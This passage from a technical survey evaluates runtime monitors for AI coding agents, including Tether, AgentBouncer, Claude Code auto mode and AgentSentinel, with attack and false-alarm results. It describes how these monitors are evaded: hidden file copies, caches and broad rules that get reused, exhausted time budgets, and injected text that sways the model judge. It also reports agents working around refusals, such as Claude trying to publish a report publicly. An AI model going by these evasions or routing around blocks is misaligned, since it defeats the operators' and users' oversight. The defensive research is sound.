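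If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the Sensitive label follows both copies and the upload still fails. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon system whose rules search a log of past events. Dogwood needs one rule for two copies in a row, another for three, and so on. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of anything written after a program had read the inventory, but it would also block the upload of an unrelated copy of a public template.

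Labels on files can fall as well as rise. If the agent then copies a public template over the report, the `copy` rule makes the report Public and the agent can upload it again.

### The SSH key and the POST request

Tether's example policy labels any file whose path ends in `/id_rsa` as Secret. Suppose the agent in the running example runs `cargo build` under this policy.

The build runs in the temporary layer. The malicious build script opens `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, so Tether adds the key to the list of files this process has read. The script then tries to send its POST request, and the proxy holds it. Tether joins the two records and infers `uploadNet(~/.ssh/id_rsa, collector.example)`, along with the same action for the numeric address. The key is Secret, only Public data may leave, and `collector.example` isn't an approved host, so the monitor refuses and the proxy drops the request. Tether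 also discards the build's output, so the agent has to remove the dependency and build again.

This also works if the script encrypts the key first, which would defeat a proxy that searches requests for private keys. Tether bases this decision on the process having read the key before sending anything, without examining the data.

For the same reason, Tether would presumably refuse a legitimate `git push` over SSH. The SSH program reads the private key and then contacts GitHub, which fits the pattern of an upload, although SSH never sends the key. Approving GitHub as a destination would allow the push, but under the example policy it would also let a build script upload the key there. A better option is to use Git over HTTPS and have a proxy add the access token, as suggested in the section on network traffic.

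Tether wouldn't help with the "Publish" click, because it monitors shell commands and not the desktop.

### Results and scope

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. In some sessions the agent does only ordinary software or system administration work, and in others it also pursues a harmful side task. The main results cover only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground, could be traced and had a counterpart among Tether's abstract actions.

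| Benchmark | Attacks blocked | False alarms in ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

On the same sessions, Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to judge each command, caught 91.6% of attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7% of ordinary sessions.

The perfect score needs qualification. The 199 attacks on the first benchmark are all variations on four side tasks. The researchers also refined their policy by running it on benchmark sessions and correcting the rules that blocked too much, so the false-alarm rates may be higher on new work. Because the sessions were recordings, the agents couldn't respond to a refusal by trying something else.

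Many other sessions fell outside the scope. Of those the researchers could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required understanding content. For example, if an agent adds a flaw to a source file it has permission to edit, the system calls are the same as for a good edit, so no label rule can distinguish the two.

Another 36.3% and 71.5% used background processes or databases. Tether's tracing ends when the main command does, and it can't follow a secret through a database table. It can detect when a command starts a background process or contacts a database, and then refuse the command or ask the user. But banning both would make Tether useless for many ordinary tasks, and Sistla and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it would cause.

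Tether decrypts HTTPS only for services that the test environment imitates. It can identify the destination of other encrypted requests, but not their contents.

### The cost of assuming the worst

System calls show that a process read one file and then wrote another, but not whether any data from the first went into the second. Tether assumes that it did. This over-approximation avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

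Of the 74 false alarms in the tests, 17 came from the agent reading secret or sensitive files. For example, `grep -r` opens every file in the directory an agent searches, including secret ones with no match. Tether then treats the agent as having read them all and blocks what the agent does next. In another 50 cases the agent edited a protected system file, and in seven it contacted a server that the task didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct, because the task hadn't asked for either action, and suggest asking the user instead of refusing.

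Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack and Tether wrongly stops 4.7% of the others, the operator will get about 47 false alarms for each attack.

Labels also tend to accumulate over a long session. In Tether, file labels can fall but T can only rise, so once an agent has read a Sensitive file, it can't send anything to most outside servers for the rest of the session, even if the message has nothing to do with the file. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using simulated teams of agents whose labels never fall. They measured the share of tool calls that ran under a high-sensitivity label, since a policy may block such calls. The share was lower when agents could pass data directly to each other instead of through a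 coordinator, and when only a few agents handled sensitive data. No arrangement removed the problem, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels.

### Testing the inference and proving the policy

Tether's decisions are only as good as its list of abstract actions. If a program copies a secret by a method the tracer doesn't recognise, the copy keeps its old label and the agent can upload it.

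Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps with fuzzing, which tests software on many random inputs. Their fuzzer generates a sequence of file operations, such as copying file A to B and then adding C to B, and gives the monitor the correct list of abstract actions for that sequence. It also writes a shell script that performs the same operations by randomly chosen methods. One script might use `cp`, while another sends the data through three programs or has the kernel transfer it directly. Tether runs the script and infers its own list of actions. If the two lists lead to different decisions or labels, the inference has a bug.

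The researchers also asked an AI agent to get around Tether in a small test environment, and fixed the weaknesses it found. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. Neither test can rule out remaining gaps, because the fuzzer tries only methods that someone has given it and the agent worked on ten tasks.

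Tether offers proofs about the policy itself. The monitor and its rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Some of the proofs apply to any policy. For instance, adding a rule that allows an action can never cancel another rule that forbids it, and a refused action never changes a label. Seven others concern the policy in the experiments, including a proof that Secret data can reach only local servers, regardless of the number or order of the agent's actions. A language model helps write these proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't make a false claim pass.

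*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) gives a related guarantee for rules that run inside the kernel. Its compiler rejects any policy that would require the kernel to block an event it can only observe, and a proof shows that the monitor it produces follows the policy.

Tether's proofs are about abstract actions, not system calls. They assume that the tracer has inferred the right actions, that the kernel, the temporary file layer and the proxy work correctly, and that the operator has labelled the data correctly. In the experiments, any file without a label of its own counts as Public and Trusted. If an operator forgets to label a file of customer records, the agent can upload it without violating any property proved in Lean.

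## Deciding whether to allow, refuse, hold or ask

Once an interceptor has worked out what an event means, fixed rules, a language model or a person must decide what happens next. When the build script in the running example tries to upload the SSH key, any of the three could refuse the upload, but they differ in speed and in the mistakes they make.

| | Fixed rules | Language-model judge | Person |
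|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Milliseconds or less | Usually seconds | Seconds to hours |
| Cost | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and maintain them | A fraction of a cent | The user's attention |
| Predictability | The same answer every time | May answer differently when the wording around a request changes | Gets worse with fatigue |
| Typical mistake | Misses harm that nobody listed, or blocks ordinary work | Accepts a harmful action that has a plausible excuse | Approves without reading |

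### How well people check permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's model judge, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

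The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own project, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the result fits ordinary use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't simply approve everything.

Part of the problem is that a prompt can show a command but not its effect on files, as with `cargo build` in the running example. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of this. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without review, for example because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

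An "always allow" button is a common way to reduce permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) considers it the worst option for long-term security, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules.

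### How AgentBouncer reaches a decision

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel presented in November 2026, combines fixed rules with a model judge. It turns each system call or web request into an access request with an operation, a resource and, for file operations only, an access mode. For example, when a shell command discards its output, the access request is `open("/dev/null", O_WRONLY)`. The operation is `open`, the resource is `/dev/null` and the mode is writing. For web traffic, the operation is the HTTP method and the resource is the URL.

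AgentBouncer looks for an answer in four places and stops at the first match:

1. The exact cache contains the judge's earlier decisions from the same run. An identical request gets the same answer.
2. The preset rules cover requests that occur in almost every task. The default set has 60 rules, which all allow something, such as running the programs in `/bin`. An operator can add rules that deny, and these override the ones that allow.
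3. The promoted rules come from the judge. When it allows a request, it can extend the approval to a parent directory or the start of a URL. If a test writes one file to a temporary folder, for instance, the judge can approve further writes to that folder.
4. The model judge decides everything else. It receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It answers "allow" or "deny" with a one-sentence justification.

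The judge has to consider whether the task needs the access and whether the access is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request however necessary it seems, and allow a safe one that the task clearly needs. For requests in between, the less necessary the access looks, the more certain the judge has to be that it is safe. This leaves the agent room to explore. For example, the judge should let it write a scratch file to `/tmp` before anyone can tell whether the file will be useful, because the write is harmless.

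The judge can answer the same request differently in different tasks. If the user wants a directory added to the shell's search path, the agent has a good reason to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, the shell's start-up file. If the user only wants a README updated, the judge should refuse the same write.

### The patch checker that deletes a file

The `validate_patch` tool, which secretly deletes the password file `/etc/gshadow`, shows how these steps work together:

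1. The agent finishes its fix and calls `validate_patch`. The harness tells AgentBouncer that the tool is starting and passes on its description and the agent's reason for using it.
2. The tool loads its libraries and opens `/dev/null`. Preset rules allow all of this.
3. The tool checks the patch, as advertised, and then requests `unlink("/etc/gshadow")`, which would delete the file. The kernel pauses the call.
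4. No cached decision or rule matches, so AgentBouncer sends the request to the judge.
5. The judge finds the deletion harmful and unrelated to checking a patch, and refuses. AgentBouncer stores the refusal, so a second attempt would fail without another model call.
6. The kernel returns a permission error to the tool, and the file stays where it is.
7. When the tool ends, the harness adds a note about the refusal to the tool's output, and the agent goes on to complete its task.

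### 340 attacks and six comparisons

To test AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel paired each of their 85 attack goals with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with hidden tests that check the fix. They delivered each goal in four ways, by prompt injection and by the three kinds of malicious code described earlier, for a total of 340 attacks. They also ran the 85 tasks without an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the judge.

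| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence | Extra model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – | – |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% | 0 |
| Llama Guard on the task description | 84.12% | 75.29% | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% | 38.1 |
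| Drift (compares tool calls with a plan) | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% | 35.3 |
| AgentSentinel (reacts to system events) | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% | 63.7 |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% | 7.8 |

With 85 tasks, each solved task adds 1.2 percentage points, so AgentBouncer's small lead over the undefended agent is probably due to chance. AgentSentinel's lead over both may also be due to chance. But the agent could clearly still do its work under AgentBouncer.

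Defences that examined only the task description and tool calls handled hidden effects poorly. Drift and the version of Llama Guard that read only the task description missed every malicious tool. When an injected instruction told the agent to run a planted script, Drift made the script part of its plan. Llama Guard stopped most attacks when it checked each tool call, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent solved only one of 85 tasks.

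*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that need no model. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In that paper's own tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions. It did worse in Joos and Pradel's tests, partly because 89.41% of the malicious tools got past it. It blocked every attack that used a planted script, but only because one rule refused any command that ran Python, which also kept the agent from testing its own code. Joos and Pradel had to translate the rules from Python to shell commands and replaced questions to the user with automatic refusals, which probably made AgentSpec block more harmless work than it normally would.

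AgentSentinel (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to AgentBouncer because it also monitors the operating system and consults a model. Hu and colleagues write that it suspends a process until the check is complete, but Joos and Pradel found that the damage was sometimes already done. Both accounts can be true, because suspending a process prevents its next step, while the system call that raised the alarm may already have finished. Hu and colleagues' formal description allows for effects that happen before the process ends.

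Their evaluation also shows that the defense depends heavily on the judge. AgentSentinel defended successfully in 96.7% of 60 attack scenarios with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 61.7% with GPT-4 Turbo. Both models are now old. AgentBouncer did somewhat better with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, with 7.65% of attacks succeeding.

### The attacks that still succeeded

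AgentBouncer failed to stop 36 of the 340 attacks. In 11 of the 17 attack categories, no attack succeeded by any route. Most of the 36 consisted of a step that isn't clearly harmful in itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive without sending it anywhere. A stricter judge would stop more of these but would also refuse reads that ordinary tasks need.

In other cases the judge lacked information. An access request shows that a program is trying to write to `~/.bashrc`, but not the contents it would write. Five of the 20 attacks that tried to put malicious code in this file succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the judge the new contents. An interceptor that stages changes, as YoloFS does, could do this easily because it would already have the changed file.

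### The cost of 28,167 decisions

In an average task without an attack, the preset rules made 96.69% of the 28,167 decisions and the two caches made 3.28%, which left 7.8 decisions for the model.

At 3.3 seconds each, those 7.8 decisions take about 26 seconds, but the average run time rose by 48 seconds, from 60 to 108. The other 22 seconds may come from pausing system calls, from the proxy or from chance differences between runs. If pausing system calls caused all of it, each paused call would add about 0.8 milliseconds. At that rate, a build with a million file requests would take 13 minutes longer, so an operator should time a large build before relying on this design.

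Without the rules and caches, the model would have to make nearly every decision. Joos and Pradel calculate that this would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the rules and caches, the judge costs less than half a cent.

### What this says about fixed policies

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without the judge, so that it refused anything the preset rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only seven of the 85 tasks (8.24%). It couldn't write to the repository, and it solved those seven only because the benchmark accepts a fix as text, which the agent could submit without changing a file.

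This shows that these 60 rules aren't enough on their own, but they are a weak example of a fixed policy. An operator relying only on rules would at least let a coding agent edit the project. The judge's instructions tell it to allow access to the task's working directory, and a rule could do that faster.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) report a better test of a realistic policy, in which they ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy gave the agent a writable workspace and access to about 205 internet domains, but no administrator rights and no way to change most of the disk. Depending on the agent, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

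A carefully chosen fixed policy therefore interferes with the agent's work much less than AgentBouncer's result without the judge suggests. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test how many attacks their policy stops, so we can't tell from their study whether it protects as well as AgentBouncer. Fixed rules work best when the operator knows in advance what the task needs. They can't handle `~/.bashrc` correctly for every task, because the right decision depends on what the user asked for.

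### Refusing one call or killing the process

Even a good judge sometimes refuses harmless requests, so it matters how much damage a wrong refusal does. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer wrongly refused something during 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. In runs with attacks, most wrong refusals concerned `/etc/passwd`, which commands such as `ls` open to find the names of files' owners. If `ls` can't open that file, it prints user numbers instead of names and carries on.

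AgentSentinel can only block an action by killing the process, so every mistaken block makes the tool call fail. The agent usually recovered by trying again, and its success rate didn't suffer. But killing a process can leave a half-written file behind or force a long build to start again. Refusing a single call is usually less disruptive, though it isn't always safe. Garfinkel found that some programs ignore the error when `setuid` is refused and continue in a more dangerous state.

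### What to tell the agent after a refusal

In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, the agents received only ordinary error messages, such as a bare "403" from a forbidden website. In runs where the network policy blocked at least one request, it blocked 10.5 on average. The researchers also read 200 runs of two tasks and found that workarounds caused nearly all of the extra cost. The agents built tools from source or looked for substitute data, and the typical cost of a run roughly tripled.

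Judging by ActPlane's tests, explanations would probably have prevented some of this, although Davidovich and colleagues had no comparison group that received them.

When AgentBouncer refuses an action, it returns only an error to the tool and explains the refusal to the agent after the tool ends. This is sensible because a malicious tool could use a detailed reason to choose its next attempt. The explanation should include the refused action, the reason, and whether the user can approve the action. It shouldn't copy text from a suspicious file or web page, since that text could carry a planted instruction into the agent's context.

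When an action is refused, the agent also needs to know whether it may try another method. If the usual package server is blocked, installing from a permitted mirror may be fine. But in an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, until auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each refusal includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

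Users also need to know what an agent does after they refuse a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one person described refusing several requests, then watching the agent continue with another approach and being unable to tell whether it was still staying within the limit. An interceptor could list later attempts to reach the same file or server next to the original refusal.

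### Text that sways the judge

An attacker can try to mislead a model judge through the text it reads. AgentBouncer doesn't show its judge tool output, where planted instructions often appear. But the judge does read the task description, and an instruction hidden there can make a harmful action look like part of the job. The two attack routes that changed the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two. Most of the extra successes were actions whose harm wasn't obvious. When an injected instruction presented a script as a mandatory check, the judge still refused to let the script overwrite the user's Amazon cloud credentials.

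AgentBouncer uses the agent's own explanation when judging an action. Joos and Pradel consider the explanation important for understanding why a tool is running, but they don't report a test without it. Anthropic's auto mode removes the explanation, along with all tool output, because the agent could talk the judge into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the judge did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when it could read this material.

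The difference may be partly because Auto mode's judge reads whole commands, which often make their purpose clear, while AgentBouncer's judge has to interpret a single file access. An operator could give the judge the agent's explanation only for requests it can't otherwise decide, and label the explanation as the agent's claim. Neither approach helps when the user pastes a malicious issue report into the task, because both judges treat the user's message as authoritative. The harness would have to mark which words the user wrote and which came from elsewhere.

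A judge can also misread a genuine instruction. In a test on 52 real overeager actions, auto mode allowed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. The judge had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

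### When an old decision no longer holds

Caching makes a model judge practical, but Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered permissions applies to it. If the judge allows the agent to run a script and something then rewrites that script, AgentBouncer would let the new version run without consulting the judge again. The danger is limited because the script still needs permission for any new file or server it tries to reach. Storing a fingerprint of the script with the decision would prevent a changed script from reusing the old permission.

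Promoted rules can be too broad. In one run, the judge let a harmless command read a file about the computer's processors and extended the approval to all of `/sys`, a directory of system information. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without being checked. Cached decisions accounted for two of AgentBouncer's 36 failures.

Judging by the published algorithm, AgentBouncer checks the exact cache before the preset rules. So if an operator adds a rule during a run to deny something the judge has already allowed, the cache will still return "allow". An operator who changes the rules should clear the cache.

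AgentBouncer discards all cached decisions at the end of a run. AgentSentinel's judge marks each approval as valid once, for the current task, or for every task, and AgentSentinel deletes the first two kinds when the task changes. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack that tried to reuse one task's approvals in the next. The attack failed with three of the four models. With GPT-4 Turbo, AgentSentinel correctly emptied the cache, but the model's summary of the new task still included the old one, so the judge approved the action again.

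### Putting the decision makers in order

Fixed rules should come first. Some should refuse actions that no task justifies, such as a build script reading an SSH key. Auto mode has similar "hard denies" for sending secrets or code to outside parties. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Other rules should allow routine operations, such as loading system libraries and editing the project.

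Holding an action is useful when its effect can be delayed. If file changes are staged, as in YoloFS and Tether, the judge could consider all of a command's changes at once, which would give it better evidence and fewer decisions to make.

The model judge should handle what remains, and it can work in two stages. In auto mode, a fast check that answers only yes or no would block 8.5% of harmless tool calls on its own. A slower check with written reasoning reviews everything the fast one flags, which reduces wrong blocks to 0.4%. However, this also lets more dangerous actions through. The two stages together miss 17% of overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone.

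An interceptor must not stop checking a process because the checks take too long. Refusing further requests or asking the user would be safer. AgentSentinel limits the total time spent on checks for each process, to 110 seconds in the experiments, so that tools don't time out. After that, it only records what the process does, so a busy build could use up the time before a harmful step, which would then go unchecked.

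AgentBouncer's judge can answer only "allow" or "deny". An operator who wants a person involved has to add "ask" as a third answer, and should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo and depend on what the user wants, such as the "Publish" click. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which uses simulated approvers, concludes that asking fewer questions helps only if they are the right ones. It also describes an attack that splits a large payment into small ones, each below the amount that requires approval. The attack succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one.

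When the harness asks for approval, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the harness's own warning before the agent's explanation, because the agent can give a calm explanation for a dangerous command. The harness should never treat an unanswered request as approved, and stopping the agent should withdraw any open request so that a late click on "approve" has no effect. Four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. Refusing after a time limit, as YoloFS does, is a better default for an agent that runs overnight.
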